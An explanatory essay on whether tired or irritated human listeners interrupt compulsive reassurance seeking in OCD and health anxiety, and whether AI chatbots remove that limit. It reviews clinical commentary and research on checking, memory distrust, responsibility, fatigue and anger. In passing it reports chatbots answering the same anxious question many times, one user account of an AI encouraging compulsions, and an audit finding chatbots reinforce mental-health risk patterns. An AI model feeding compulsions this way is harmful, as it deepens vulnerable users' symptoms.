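# Fatigue and boundaries in human conversation, and their absence in AI assistants

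## The claim that human limits protect people

People get tired of answering the same question, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not. Suppose a woman on her way to work phones her partner, who is still at home, to ask whether the stove is off. He checks and tells her it is. She calls again from the bus and three more times from her desk. On the fifth call he tells her sharply that he has already looked and won't look again, and she puts the phone away. The next day nobody is at home, so she describes to a chatbot how she turned the knobs and asks whether the stove could still be on. The chatbot says this is very unlikely and explains why. She asks again with one detail changed. By lunchtime she has asked fifty times, and the chatbot has answered politely each time.

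The stove example is invented, but its second half has real counterparts. *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), an article in Vox, describes a writer in New York who was afraid that her partner would die on a plane. She asked ChatGPT for the odds, then whether the type of plane mattered, then whether the route did. She continued for two hours, although she knew at the time that it wasn't helping.

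A number of clinicians and commentators now interpret such cases the same way. They think that friends and relatives eventually tire or set a limit, that this limit does the person asking some good, and that a chatbot doesn't provide it.

### Who makes the claim

In *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, a letter by two Dublin psychiatrists, Friars and Flynn (2025) contrasted people's "inherently finite patience" with the seemingly limitless replies of chatbots. They suggested that because chatbots give no social cues for "enough is enough", they may sustain cycles that would once have been self-limiting. Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, wrote in a newspaper article, *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy*, that a loved one's exasperation is painful at first but can push an anxious person to look for professional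 help. The most scholarly version comes from Yale, where Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) wrote in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that "family members tire, clinicians set boundaries, and friends push back." In *Understanding or undermining?*, the clinical psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani (2026) lists excessive reassurance seeking among several patterns that chatbots might reinforce. The idea also appears outside clinical writing, in *Too Helpful to Help* (2026), an ethics commentary from USC's engineering school, and in a student thesis at Leiden by Wang (2026).

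These writers agree about chatbots, but they agree less about what the human listener contributes. In the Vox article, a friend who is asked the same thing fifty times realises that something is going on, which a rested friend could also do. Saini and Bailen's relative gets frustrated, and the benefit they describe is a visit to a therapist rather than fewer questions. For the exposure therapist Melissa Harrison, in the Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, part of the effect comes before anyone refuses anything, because a client may hold back from asking her mother a hundred questions on one topic in a day. Harrison also makes the most cautious claim, that fatigue and pushback "sometimes" help to interrupt the cycle.

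These texts, which include a letter, a newspaper essay and a theoretical article, report no measurements of the protective effect. Zaboski and colleagues cite no study for their remark about tired families, and they say that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens the learning that treatment depends on.

### OCD, reassurance, accommodation and ERP

Most of the patients in this literature have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A person with OCD has distressing intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and performs repeated acts to relieve the distress (compulsions). Rechecking the stove is a familiar compulsion, and asking someone else whether it is off can be one too. The relief is brief, and giving in to the compulsion tends to strengthen the next doubt. Health anxiety works similarly. UT Southwestern's *Illness anxiety disorder* describes people who mistake minor symptoms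 for the worst possible illness and become more worried as they seek reassurance.

Everybody asks for reassurance now and then, but reassurance seeking is excessive when a person repeatedly asks others for certainty that a feared thing is not so, although they have already answered. Karr, a psychologist writing for the International OCD Foundation, gives the example of a partner who keeps asking "Do you still love me?" and scrutinises every response. A person seeking support asks for help coping with the distress rather than for certainty. For example, they might say "I'm frightened about the stove, will you stay on the line for a minute?" instead of asking "Are you sure it's off?" for the fifth time.

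Relatives often join in a patient's rituals by answering the ritual question, looking at the stove again, or driving home to check it. Clinicians use the term "accommodation" for anything relatives do to ease a patient's anxiety by taking part in rituals or helping the patient avoid triggers.

In exposure and response prevention (ERP), the main psychological treatment for OCD, the patient instead faces a trigger and refrains from the act that would relieve the fear. The woman with the stove would leave the house, have the thought about a fire, and not phone. Therapists class the phone call as a safety behaviour, an act that briefly reduces fear but keeps her from learning that the danger was small or that she could bear the doubt. Learning this takes time, so her surroundings need to leave some delay, discomfort and uncertainty in place, which Zaboski and colleagues call therapeutic friction.

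### Tired listeners and deliberate ones

The partner in the example stopped because he had had enough. He might have taken eight calls after a better night's sleep, or two with a sick child in the house. His refusal was an involuntary limit because it came from his own state, and he did not choose it for her good.

A boundary is a limit that the listener sets on purpose and can explain. In *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (Blog of the APA, 2026), a therapist describes regularly naming a client's pattern of reassurance seeking in session, then guiding him to notice the distress underneath and hold back his usual request for reassurance. In *Chatbot therapy will make you a monster* (UnHerd, 2026), another therapist defends fixed 50-minute sessions with minimal contact in between. That limit is in place before the therapist gets tired, and the frustration it causes becomes material for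 the therapy.

The commentators tend to mention involuntary and deliberate limits together. In the Yale line, families tire (involuntary), clinicians set boundaries (deliberate), and friends push back, which could be either. Dolan (2026), in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*, summarises Abbasi Jondani as holding that friends and family "eventually become frustrated or set firm boundaries", which also pairs an involuntary reaction with a deliberate one.

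The difference between boundaries and fatigue matters because researchers can study boundaries much more rigorously. They can teach some relatives to decline ritual questions, leave other families on a waiting list, and compare the patients afterwards. They can't reasonably make relatives tired or irritable for a study, so they mostly rely on interviews, questionnaires and observation. Cause and effect are hard to separate with these methods, since a relative may be irritable because the patient is getting worse. A successful trial of taught boundaries is therefore not evidence that irritation protects anyone.

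Such a trial may still be the more useful evidence for AI, because a program doesn't get tired and any limit on it has to be added by someone. An added limit doesn't necessarily resemble a therapist's boundary. A message cap that a company sets to save on computing costs would arrive at an arbitrary moment and for reasons unrelated to the user, much like the partner's temper.

### Five links

For the whole claim to hold, five things have to be true:

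1. Human listeners do stop answering.
2. Their stopping reduces the asking.
3. Less asking helps the asker.
4. AI assistants remove the stop.
5. A limit designed into an AI system can restore the benefit.

Diaries or recordings could in principle show whether listeners stop answering repeated questions. Relatives answering less and less as the repeats mounted would support the claim that they do, while families who go on answering for years would count against it. That clinicians have a term for this behavior, accommodation, suggests that they do meet such families. Zaboski and colleagues call human accommodation self-limiting, since relatives may refuse, negotiate or join the treatment. But they also warn that symptoms often worsen when relatives take part in rituals, which implies that some relatives do not refuse.

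A count of refusals would also miss the people who never ask because they don't want to be a nuisance. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. One poster, whose words Barkhuff rephrased for privacy, used ChatGPT for decisions such as what to study and said that otherwise "I'd keep asking my parents all the time." The parents' patience influenced this person's behaviour even though the parents hadn't said anything.

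If a listener refuses to give reassurance, the person may seek it elsewhere. Zaboski and colleagues describe people with OCD as seeking reassurance persistently and often covertly, and they expect patients who stop asking a chatbot to turn to search engines, forums or family. Another of Barkhuff's posters was asking ChatGPT instead of friends, and guessed that the friends saw the end of the questions as an improvement. A fair test therefore has to count all requests for reassurance, whether to people, websites or programs, for some days after a refusal. A fall in the total would support the claim, while the same number of requests made elsewhere would count against it. A test of Saini and Bailen's version would instead measure whether people whose relatives lost patience enter treatment sooner than people whose relatives did not.

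Zaboski and colleagues cite meta-analyses showing that exposure and response prevention (ERP) has large effects on symptoms, but these do not settle whether asking less is good for the asker outside therapy. An ERP patient has agreed to refrain, works through planned steps, and has a therapist to help. A person whose partner hangs up in the middle of a panic has none of this. Better evidence would come from studies that measure patients' symptoms weeks after a change in a listener led them to ask less. It would count against the claim in this case if patients asked less but stayed as afraid, or if they began driving home to check. Even improved symptoms would not show that silence is best, and Zaboski and colleagues write that an environment that never answers "is not optimal".

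The claim that AI removes the stop raises two questions, the first being whether assistants really do keep answering. Anyone can test that by putting the same worry to a model fifty times and recording the replies. According to USC's commentary, assistants will never impose a "that's enough". But Barkhuff found one poster who reported that ChatGPT had one day stopped answering reassurance questions entirely, and another who said that an AI system had encouraged compulsions. More systematic tests have begun to appear. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports on an audit of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, with OCD among the simulated users' five vulnerabilities. Those conversations ran to ten turns at most, far short of fifty. Zaboski and colleagues also point out that companies change their products without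 notice, so any such result holds only for a particular product at a particular time.

Whether an assistant removes a human limit also depends on what the person would have done without it. Search engines don't tire either, and Friars and Flynn present the Google search bar as the chatbot's predecessor. Karr cites research suggesting that people may already seek reassurance online as much as they seek it from one another. Someone who would otherwise have searched the web fifty times loses no human limit by asking a chatbot instead. Zaboski and colleagues propose comparing episodes of chatbot and human reassurance in the same person, matched for content and initial distress, and measuring the time until the next episode. They predict a shorter interval after the chatbot, and they say an equal or longer one would disconfirm the prediction.

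Several writers and clinicians have proposed designed limits. Barkhuff suggests that AI systems could decline repeated questions and pause conversations that have lasted for hours. In Dolan's report, Abbasi Jondani recommends soft time limits and software that detects repetitive queries and points the user towards other people or professional help. In *Risky loops*, DT Next's condensed reprint of their essay, Saini and Bailen say they have seen patients effectively use a "speed bump", a set of pre-written instructions that tell the chatbot to withhold reassurance. This is a clinical impression, with no comparison group.

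A convincing test would randomly assign the limit to some users, then track their symptoms and how often they ask, in the chatbot and elsewhere, for weeks. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's three-year account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, shows why the follow-up matters. It distinguishes between a chatbot's proposal to stop, an actual change in checking, and learning that shows in later episodes. A company might be able to see from its logs that a user closed the chat after such a proposal, but not whether the user then took another reading. It would count against designed limits if users opened a new session, which Zaboski and colleagues expect a sufficiently distressed patient to do, or if the limits mostly stopped people who had needed the answer.

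Some of the five links could be true even if others are false. If most relatives turn out never to set limits, then AI has taken little away from those families, and the nostalgic part of the claim is wrong. A well-designed limit might still help them, because it would supply something the relatives never did. Human limits might also protect people very well even if every attempt to imitate them in software failed.

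### Whom the evidence covers

Nearly all the evidence on these links concerns OCD and health anxiety, where the harm of repeated reassurance is best understood. Zaboski and colleagues consider their argument strongest for OCD and weaker even for related conditions such as compulsive hair pulling, where relief comes from the act itself rather than from what another party says. Harrison reports the same pattern of AI use in clients with social anxiety, postpartum anxiety and low self-esteem. That suggests the pattern extends beyond OCD and health anxiety, but it is one therapist's observation.

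People with OCD are a small share of chatbot users. About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to Pew figures cited by Psychiatric Times (2026), while Barkhuff gives the lifetime prevalence of OCD in the United States as 2.3%. If people with OCD use chatbots about as much as everyone else, roughly one user in forty has had the disorder at some point. The others may repeat a question for ordinary reasons. Someone who asks five times how a mortgage works has probably not understood the first four explanations, and a listener who snaps at the fifth request doesn't help. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship research, reports that users see a chatbot's constant availability as a distinct benefit. It also notes that simply believing support is available is associated with better outcomes, which is hard to reconcile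 with the idea that people in general do better when the listener might run out of patience.

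## How reassurance seeking sustains itself

Most people stop asking for reassurance once they have an answer they trust. *Please help me* (Halldorsson, 2015), a doctoral thesis on reassurance seeking, describes how children ask their parents whether something is safe, learn from the replies, and ask less as they come to trust their own judgement. Adults seek reassurance from doctors and electricians in much the same way. People with OCD or health anxiety can keep asking for years, and psychologists have offered several partly competing explanations for this.

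### One round of the loop

The woman on the bus has the thought that the stove might still be on. *Understanding and treating obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Salkovskis, 1999) cites research in which at least 90% of the general population had intrusive thoughts with the same content as obsessions. In Salkovskis's view, people with obsessions differ in how they interpret these thoughts. Most people let the thought pass, but she takes it to mean that a fire would be her fault and that she has to prevent it. That frightens her, so she phones her partner to ask. He says the stove is off, and her fear drops. A few minutes later she wonders whether he checked the back ring, or whether he answered without looking, and she phones again.

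*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) reports interviews of about 90 minutes with 20 people in the UK about seeking reassurance. Ten had OCD and ten had health anxiety, and eight in each group sought reassurance every day. All ten people with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, and one compared it to having a weight taken off her shoulder. Only half of the health-anxious group felt any better. Both groups said the doubts soon came back. One woman with health anxiety would think "oh thank goodness" at the doctor's answer, then leave the consulting room and immediately remember something else she should have asked.

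Participants with OCD tended to watch the other person's face and weigh how confident the answer sounded, while those with health anxiety wanted doctors, scans and blood tests. Some of the health-anxious participants dismissed a reply almost as soon as they heard it.

A listener may not notice that someone is asking for reassurance. One participant with OCD, unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps, would call someone in to look at a tap she said was behaving strangely, then say the problem had stopped. Halldorsson imagines a man afraid of skin cancer who wears lederhosen to his doctor's appointment so that the moles on his legs are visible. The doctor doesn't mention them, and the man goes home reassured.

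These interviews are good evidence of how the loop feels to people in it. They can't show how common each experience is, because Halldorsson and Salkovskis recruited only people who already reported asking for reassurance excessively, and all 20 were white. No second researcher independently coded all the transcripts.

### Relief as a reward

The oldest explanation is negative reinforcement, in which an act becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. The partner's answer removes the woman's dread, so she is more likely to phone the next time she feels it.

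In the 1970s the psychologist Stanley Rachman and his colleagues tested whether compulsions bring relief or, as one theory predicted, worsen a patient's mood and lead to more doubt. In the best known of the experiments, which Salkovskis recounts, the researchers put 12 people with checking compulsions in a situation that provoked the urge to check. When patients checked right away, their anxiety fell immediately. When the researchers asked them not to check, their anxiety fell by a similar amount over about an hour. Checking brought relief sooner, but the patients didn't need it to calm down. This finding became part of the basis for exposure and response prevention (ERP).

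The closest equivalent for reassurance is a questionnaire study, *Reassuringly calm* (Salkovskis and Kobori, 2015), in which 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people reported how they felt after getting reassurance and after not getting it. Both anxious groups reported short-term relief, followed by a return of the discomfort and of the urge to ask. The healthy group reported no significant return. The people who sought the most reassurance also reported the strongest return of anxiety. The loop would produce that last result, but it would also appear if people with more persistent doubts asked more often. The participants were also recalling past episodes and may not have remembered accurately how they felt.

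Negative reinforcement does not easily explain why health-anxious people would keep asking when it doesn't make them feel better. Eight of the ten asked daily and five got no relief, so at least three asked every day without getting any. Perhaps an occasional good answer is enough to sustain the habit. Halldorsson thinks instead that anxious people seek safety more than calm. He describes a man with OCD who asks his partner whether he is clean enough, although he knows that asking will make him more anxious. The man would rather be anxious than be responsible for poisoning his children.

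### Crediting the answer

Salkovskis proposed a different explanation in 1991. It starts with the question of why the woman hasn't learned that her doubts are false alarms, even though she has left home hundreds of times and the house has never burned down.

His answer was that people credit their precautions. When a person with contamination fears washes and then doesn't fall ill, they may believe they narrowly escaped illness by washing. Likewise, the woman comes home to an intact kitchen and concludes that she was right to phone. An uneventful day would have been evidence against her fear if she hadn't called, but because she did, it seems to show that phoning works. She can therefore have years of good outcomes without becoming any less afraid.

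Several experiments support this account for safety behaviours in general. In one that Halldorsson reviews, researchers asked 18 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia (fear of places that are hard to leave) to face a feared situation, and told them either to keep using their safety behaviours or to drop them. Dropping them worked better. But other results conflict with the account. People afraid of snakes who were offered protective clothing approached the snake faster than a comparison group and lost as much fear. A study of people afraid of spiders also found no reliable harm from safety behaviours. Rachman himself argued in 2008, with two colleagues, that careful use of such behaviours could make treatment easier to tolerate.

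It isn't clear which of these results applies to reassurance. A person wearing gloves can still see that the snake doesn't attack, whereas the partner's answer is about the thing the woman fears. That might make reassurance worse than gloves, but none of these experiments tested this. In 2015, Halldorsson still called the claim that reassurance works as a safety behaviour an "untested idea".

Some fears also can't be disproved in any useful amount of time. Salkovskis gives the example of someone who believes that blasphemous thoughts will send them to hell. Such a person could go decades without asking for reassurance and still not learn whether the fear was justified. He therefore recommends that therapists spend less effort on disproving the feared event and more on building a less threatening explanation of the patient's experience.

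### Answers that come too early

Inhibitory-learning theory, a newer account of ERP that Zaboski and colleagues use in their analysis of chatbots, also concerns what people fail to learn, but it places the failure earlier. It holds that during exposure the patient forms a new association between stove and safety, which competes with the old one between stove and fire and can suppress it without erasing it. The new association comes from the gap between what the patient expected and what happened, which psychologists call expectancy violation.

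For this to work, the woman has to expect something bad. Suppose she leaves home predicting that if nobody looks at the stove, the kitchen will be on fire by noon. If she doesn't phone, and noon passes without a fire, her prediction has failed. If her partner tells her at ten to nine that the stove is off, she stops expecting a fire, so the intact kitchen doesn't surprise her. She may also have predicted that she couldn't do any work until she knew. If she gets an answer within two minutes, she never finds out whether she could have.

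In Salkovskis's account, reassurance does its harm afterwards, when she explains to herself why nothing happened. In this theory, the harm occurs when she gets the answer, because it ends her uncertainty before she can test her prediction. The theory also gives less weight to the gradual fall in anxiety that Rachman's checkers showed, since patients can calm down without being surprised by anything.

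Zaboski and colleagues conclude from the theory that even a patient who tolerates uncertainty well and has a well-planned treatment can fail to learn if the people around them answer every question immediately.

### Handing over responsibility

Rachman (2002), in *A cognitive theory of compulsive checking*, proposed that people check compulsively when they feel a special responsibility for preventing harm and can't be sure that the danger has passed. In his theory, three "multipliers" determine how intensely and how long they check: how responsible they feel, how likely they think the harm is, and how serious they expect it to be. If these factors do multiply, bringing any one of them close to zero should remove most of the urge to check, even if the other two stay high.

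This suggests how an answer can help someone who doesn't quite believe it. Once the partner has said that the stove is off, a fire would be partly his mistake. The woman may think a fire just as likely and terrible as before, but she would no longer be solely responsible for it. Rachman calls reassurance seeking "checking by proxy", according to the evidence blog National Elf Service. The participant with the bathroom taps described the same effect, saying that once someone else was the last to have looked at them, "it's not my fault".

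*Cognitive-behavior therapy for compulsive checking in OCD*, a treatment guide by Radomsky, Shafran, Rachman and colleagues, gives everyday examples. Patients who are afraid of driving over bridges usually feel better if someone else drives. Leaving home in the morning is easier when another person will be leaving later.

This account has stronger experimental support than the others. In a 1976 study, Roper and Rachman provoked checking urges in patients' own homes and found that they felt much less discomfort when the experimenter was present. Roper and Rachman suggested that some of the responsibility had passed to the experimenter. Radomsky and colleagues report later experiments in which researchers raised or lowered patients' responsibility for actions such as using the stove, and the urge to check rose or fell with it.

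In *Why do people seek reassurance and check repeatedly?*, Parrish and Radomsky describe an earlier study in which they had people without OCD sort pills. They told one group that the results would help develop a safe system for distributing medicines in a developing country, and the other that the study was about how quickly and accurately people could sort by colour and shape. The first group felt stronger urges both to check and to ask for reassurance. This is causal evidence that responsibility and threat together increase the wish to ask, but it does not separate their effects, because telling people that their work could affect patients raises both.

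The interviews by Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that handing over responsibility matters more in OCD than in health anxiety.

| What participants said they wanted from reassurance | OCD (of 10) | Health anxiety (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To prevent or prepare for a catastrophe | 6 | 6 |
| To share or pass on responsibility | 7 | 2 |
| To be certain | 6 | none reported |
| To feel better | 2 | 5 |

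With groups this small, only the larger differences deserve attention. Halldorsson and Salkovskis also concede that their interview may have missed the kind of responsibility they expected in health anxiety, namely wanting to make sure a doctor has had the chance to notice something wrong.

Theorists also disagree about whether the asker wants information. Rachman thought that people who seek reassurance almost always know what the answer will be, and he later wrote that they want a response rather than information as such. Halldorsson replies that even the hundredth "yes" is informative, because the asker learns from it that nothing has changed. If he is right, an answer also goes out of date. Something could change between a "yes" at nine o'clock and half past, which gives an anxious person a reason to ask again.

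### What repetition does to memory

In the second part of his theory, Rachman proposed that checking continues because repeated checking makes people feel more responsible, makes the harm seem more likely, and weakens their confidence in their own memory. Researchers have tested the claim about memory many times.

Van den Hout and Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, had healthy volunteers operate a gas stove on a computer screen, in two experiments with 39 and 40 people. In each round, the volunteers turned on three of the stove's six rings, turned them off again and checked them. After the first round, they said which rings they had checked and rated how confident they were and how vivid and detailed the memory was. Half then repeated the task about twenty times with the stove, while the other half did the same with light bulbs. Finally, everyone checked the stove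 once more and answered the same questions.

Both groups could still say fairly accurately which rings they had checked. But those who had checked the stove over and over trusted the memory much less, and found it less vivid and detailed. The volunteers with the light bulbs showed no such drop. Van den Hout and Kindt propose that repetition makes the task familiar, and that people take in less of what they see during a familiar task, so their memory of the last round is faint and they distrust it.

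The effect has held up well. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 experiments of this kind with about 1,600 participants, only 93 of whom had OCD. Compared with the control task, repeated checking lowered confidence, vividness and detail by about 0.9 standard deviations each, which psychologists regard as a large effect. Memory accuracy also fell by about a third of a standard deviation, so the distrust may be partly justified. The paper also reports a new experiment in which 88 students sped up over roughly the first ten rounds, as one would expect if checking were becoming automatic.

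The effect also occurs away from computer screens. *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault, 2006) found it with 50 students and a real kitchen stove, using a kitchen tap as the control. It may not be specific to checking, since *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (Medway and Jones, 2013) found that repeatedly using an object also leads people to distrust their memory of it. There is also some evidence that this distrust in turn encourages checking. A review, *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, describes an experiment in which people whose confidence in their memory had dropped felt more doubt and stronger urges to check.

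One study, *To check or not to check* (Haring, 2005), found the opposite. Haring guided 44 students and 20 people with OCD by telephone through checks in their own homes. After both single and repeated checks, they were more confident in their memory, felt less responsible, and thought harm less likely and less severe. The timing of the ratings may explain part of the disagreement. Haring compared ratings from before and after checking, while people in the stove experiments gave their first ratings after they had already checked once. A first check could well increase confidence and the next twenty reduce it. But that would explain Haring's result for repeated checks only if participants made too few of them for the decline to set in.

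### From checking to asking

The woman who keeps phoning is repeating a conversation, not her own actions as people do in the stove experiments, but her calls plausibly blur together in a similar way. By the fourth call she may know that her partner said yes but no longer remember how he said it, and people with OCD pay close attention to that kind of detail. This is an inference from research on checking, though, and Parrish and Radomsky point out that few studies have examined whether checking and reassurance seeking share the same mechanisms.

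Their pill-sorting experiment provides some evidence about what makes people want to ask for reassurance, but none about how an answer affects the next request. Evidence for that link comes mostly from patients' own accounts. Questionnaires taken at one point in time don't help much. For instance, in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Haciomeroglu (2020) found that among 53 patients, those with more severe symptoms sought reassurance more carefully. Haciomeroglu treats the symptoms as the cause of the asking but acknowledges that the asking may also worsen the symptoms.

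Salkovskis and Kobori called for studies that follow people over time and deliberately provoke reassurance seeking. A direct test would be to reassure some people who ask, withhold reassurance from others, and count how often each group asks again over the following hours. None of the studies above did this. The loop is a reasonable interpretation of a good deal of indirect evidence, and patients recognise it, but it is unknown how much each answer adds to the number of later questions.

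### Reassurance and support

Salkovskis and Kobori are wary of relatives trying to break the loop by just refusing to answer. They call reassurance the "only fix" that people with OCD have without treatment, and they consider it potentially harmful simply to tell patients and families that it makes things worse. Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *How Do I Say This?*, likewise note that withholding reassurance may reduce the asking but increase distress.

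Halldorsson and Salkovskis propose that relatives offer support instead, which means helping with the distress without discussing whether there is any danger. Suppose the woman asks, "Are you sure the stove's off?" A reassuring reply would be, "Yes, I've just looked, and all the knobs are at zero." A supportive reply would be, "You sound really frightened. I won't go over the stove again, but I'll stay on the phone until you get to the office."

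The two replies address different problems. Therapists in this tradition ask patients to compare two theories about what is wrong. Here, theory A is that the house is in danger, and theory B is that the house is fine and the woman is having a bad bout of worry. The reassuring reply says that there is no danger, but it still focuses on the stove, which is the concern under theory A. The supportive reply deals with the worry.

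Many of the people interviewed didn't distinguish reassurance from support. Seven of the ten with health anxiety, and one of the ten with OCD, couldn't think of a time when they had sought support for their problem. Five of those seven regarded reassurance as a form of support, and still couldn't recall an instance after hearing the interviewer's definition and examples. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that health-anxious people consider their fears reasonable. Someone who believes they may have cancer wants a scan rather than comfort for their anxiety.

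The participants with OCD said that people gave them support gladly and that it strengthened their relationships. But they sought it only now and then, and mostly when they felt low or hopeless rather than anxious. Their good experiences with support therefore mostly came at different times from their requests for reassurance. Treatment trials would need to test whether support would satisfy someone in the middle of a fresh doubt.

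The two may also be hard to separate in practice. The man in lederhosen was reassured by a doctor who said nothing about his moles, and Roper and Rachman's patients felt better just because an experimenter was in the room. A partner who stays on the phone without mentioning the stove could have the same effect. The woman might reason that he would surely say something if it were on, and that if he is wrong, he will share the blame for the fire.

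## What fatigue and irritation do in a conversation

If each answer makes another question more likely, a listener who stops answering, perhaps because he is tired or annoyed, might interrupt the loop. Psychologists' theories about what those feelings are for mostly concern the person who has them, here the listener, so any benefit to the asker would be a side effect.

### Fatigue as a sign of better things to do

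*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Myers and colleagues, 2013) proposes an alternative to the view that mental fatigue sets in as thinking uses up a physical resource. People can concentrate on only a few things at once, so attending to one task means giving up other uses of that attention. The value of the best alternative is the task's opportunity cost. In this theory, the mind keeps weighing a task's benefits against its costs, and the person experiences the result as effort. As the balance gets worse, the task feels harder and the person puts less into it.

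Suppose the partner is working on a tax return when the woman phones about the stove. The first call is worth the interruption, because the stove might really be on. By the fifth, he has nothing new to tell her and the tax return is still unfinished, so even a twenty-second call feels like hard work. On an idle Sunday, he might take ten calls before he felt the same. His weariness depends on both her questions and what else he could be doing, and she can't tell from his voice how much is due to each.

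*The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* (Daw, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a formal account in which the brain tracks opportunity costs over time and people feel them as fatigue or boredom. There is also evidence for a more physical cause. *Operational drift* (2026), a paper about research on mental recovery in natural surroundings, cites findings that long, demanding mental work leads to a build-up of glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, in part of the prefrontal cortex. This makes it harder for the brain to control its attention. The paper warns that tasks of five or ten minutes may be too short to have this effect and may cause boredom instead. By that standard, a few phone calls wouldn't cause this kind of fatigue, but answering a child's same questions for hours every evening might. The two explanations are compatible, since a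 chemical build-up could be one of the costs that the mind takes into account.

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, object that it isn't clear which costs the theory is about. They imagine someone reading a difficult book for a book club instead of watching television. Reading is an effort at first, but the effort disappears when the book turns out to be good, even though television is as attractive as before. So effort seems to depend on how a task compares with the alternatives. But someone cycling up a steep hill to a party still feels the effort after hearing that Beyoncé is there, even though the party is now more appealing. In that case, the effort seems to depend on the hill. Many costs also involve no feeling of effort. For example, a child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a telling-off, but doesn't find watching television hard work.

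Holton and Holton think people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as pain, fatigue or frustration, that prompts them to do something. The partner's effort would then be in staying patient, and it would end when he hung up, even if he was still annoyed. They also point out that in a heated argument, it takes effort to stop. If so, irritation can prolong an exchange. A partner who snaps "I've told you four times!" may spend the next ten minutes defending how carefully he checked, which will give the woman plenty of reassurance.

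### Anger as a demand for consideration

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides proposed in 2009 that anger evolved to settle conflicts in the angry person's favour. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* summarises their account, in which anger leads people to withhold benefits or inflict harm, and this makes the other person give more weight to the angry person's welfare.

Researchers in this tradition call that weight the welfare tradeoff ratio. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form of cyberaggression* expresses it as an inequality. A person will do something that benefits them at your expense when

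b > w × c

where b is the benefit to them, c is the cost to you, and w is how much they value your welfare relative to their own. To put invented numbers on the stove example, say that a phone call brings the woman relief worth 6 and costs her partner 4. If she values his welfare as much as her own, w is 1, and she phones because 6 is more than 4. If his anger raises w to 2, the cost counts as 8 and she doesn't phone.

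*Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* (2025) derives predictions from the theory. People should get angrier the more an act burdens them, and less angry the more it benefits the other person. They should also be angrier if someone burdens them on purpose. A partner who doesn't realise how frightened the woman is would then be angrier than one who does, because he sees an interruption that hardly helps her. He should also be angrier if he thinks she could easily stop.

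The inequality also shows why anger may not work on a frightened person. If she believes the house could burn down, relief (b) might be worth 50 to her, and w would have to exceed 12.5 before she put the phone away. She could care about her partner a great deal and still call. Her problem is the size of b, which his anger does not reduce.

*Strength is negatively associated with depression* notes that anger from someone who can't impose costs may have no effect or provoke retaliation. It also cites studies in which physically stronger people were more prone to anger. Those studies fit the theory that anger evolved for bargaining, but they don't show that it did, because strong people may simply have learned that getting angry works for them.

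### Whether people notice that a listener wants to stop

For fatigue to tell the asker anything, she has to notice it. The best evidence on this comes from a study of ordinary conversations that Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues published in 2021. He describes it in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?*

The researchers first surveyed 806 people online about their most recent conversation, which was usually with a partner, friend or relative. They asked whether the person had felt ready for it to end at any point. Only 17% said it had ended at that point, while 48% said it had gone on too long and 34% had never felt ready for it to end. On average, conversations were seven minutes longer or shorter than people wanted.

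In the second study, the researchers paired up 366 people in a laboratory and told them to talk for as long as they liked, from one to 45 minutes. They left out 57 pairs who were still talking at 45 minutes, though including them didn't change the results. Of the remaining people, 16% said the conversation had ended when they wanted, 52% had wanted to stop sooner, and 31% had wanted to go on. Only about 2% of the conversations ended when both people wanted, according to the Harvard Gazette (2021), and only 30% ended when at least one of them wanted.

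On average, the times when two partners wanted to stop talking were ten minutes apart. Participants' guesses about when their partner had wanted to stop were off by nine minutes. Mastroianni thinks there is no reliable sign that someone wants to leave, because people who want to leave do the same things as people who don't, such as looking away or saying "wow".

*Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor* (Schroeder, 2021) suggests that the wish to stop may pass, since a dull conversation can become interesting again. Mastroianni's team had checked this in a further survey, in which 91% of those who had felt ready to leave said they felt that way until the end. An article in The Conversation (2021) interprets the mismatch more kindly, as a sign that people cooperate by responding to each other's cues until they can part without giving offence.

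Around half the participants in these studies kept talking after they wanted to stop, and their partners were poor judges of when that was. These results count against a simple version of the claim that human limits protect people, because a tired listener may give no sign of it for a long time. However, most participants were enjoying themselves, and none was repeatedly asking an anxious question.

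Irritation is easier to see. In *When Politics Gets Personal* (2025), an interview study of how students handle political conversations, a 23-year-old woman described a man who gives her a certain look, "and I know it's time to drop it." Someone with OCD who studies faces for signs of doubt might see the same look and wonder whether her partner is hiding something about the stove.

### When irritation seems to confirm the fear

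In 1976 the psychologist James Coyne proposed that depressed people can drive away those they depend on by asking for reassurance. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend*, a study of loneliness, anxiety and depression, outlines the sequence. A depressed person feels guilty or worthless and asks people close to them for reassurance. Those people offer support at first, but the depressed person doubts that they mean it and asks again. Their supporters become irritated and eventually reject them, which in Coyne's theory deepens the depression.

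Research on depression usually concerns questions about a person's own worth, such as "Do you still love me?" When the partner snaps at her fifth "Do you still love me?", his tone is evidence about the answer, whereas snapping at the fifth call about the stove has no bearing on whether the stove is on. He may love her and be sick of the question, but she has good reason to be more worried than before, and therefore to ask a sixth time.

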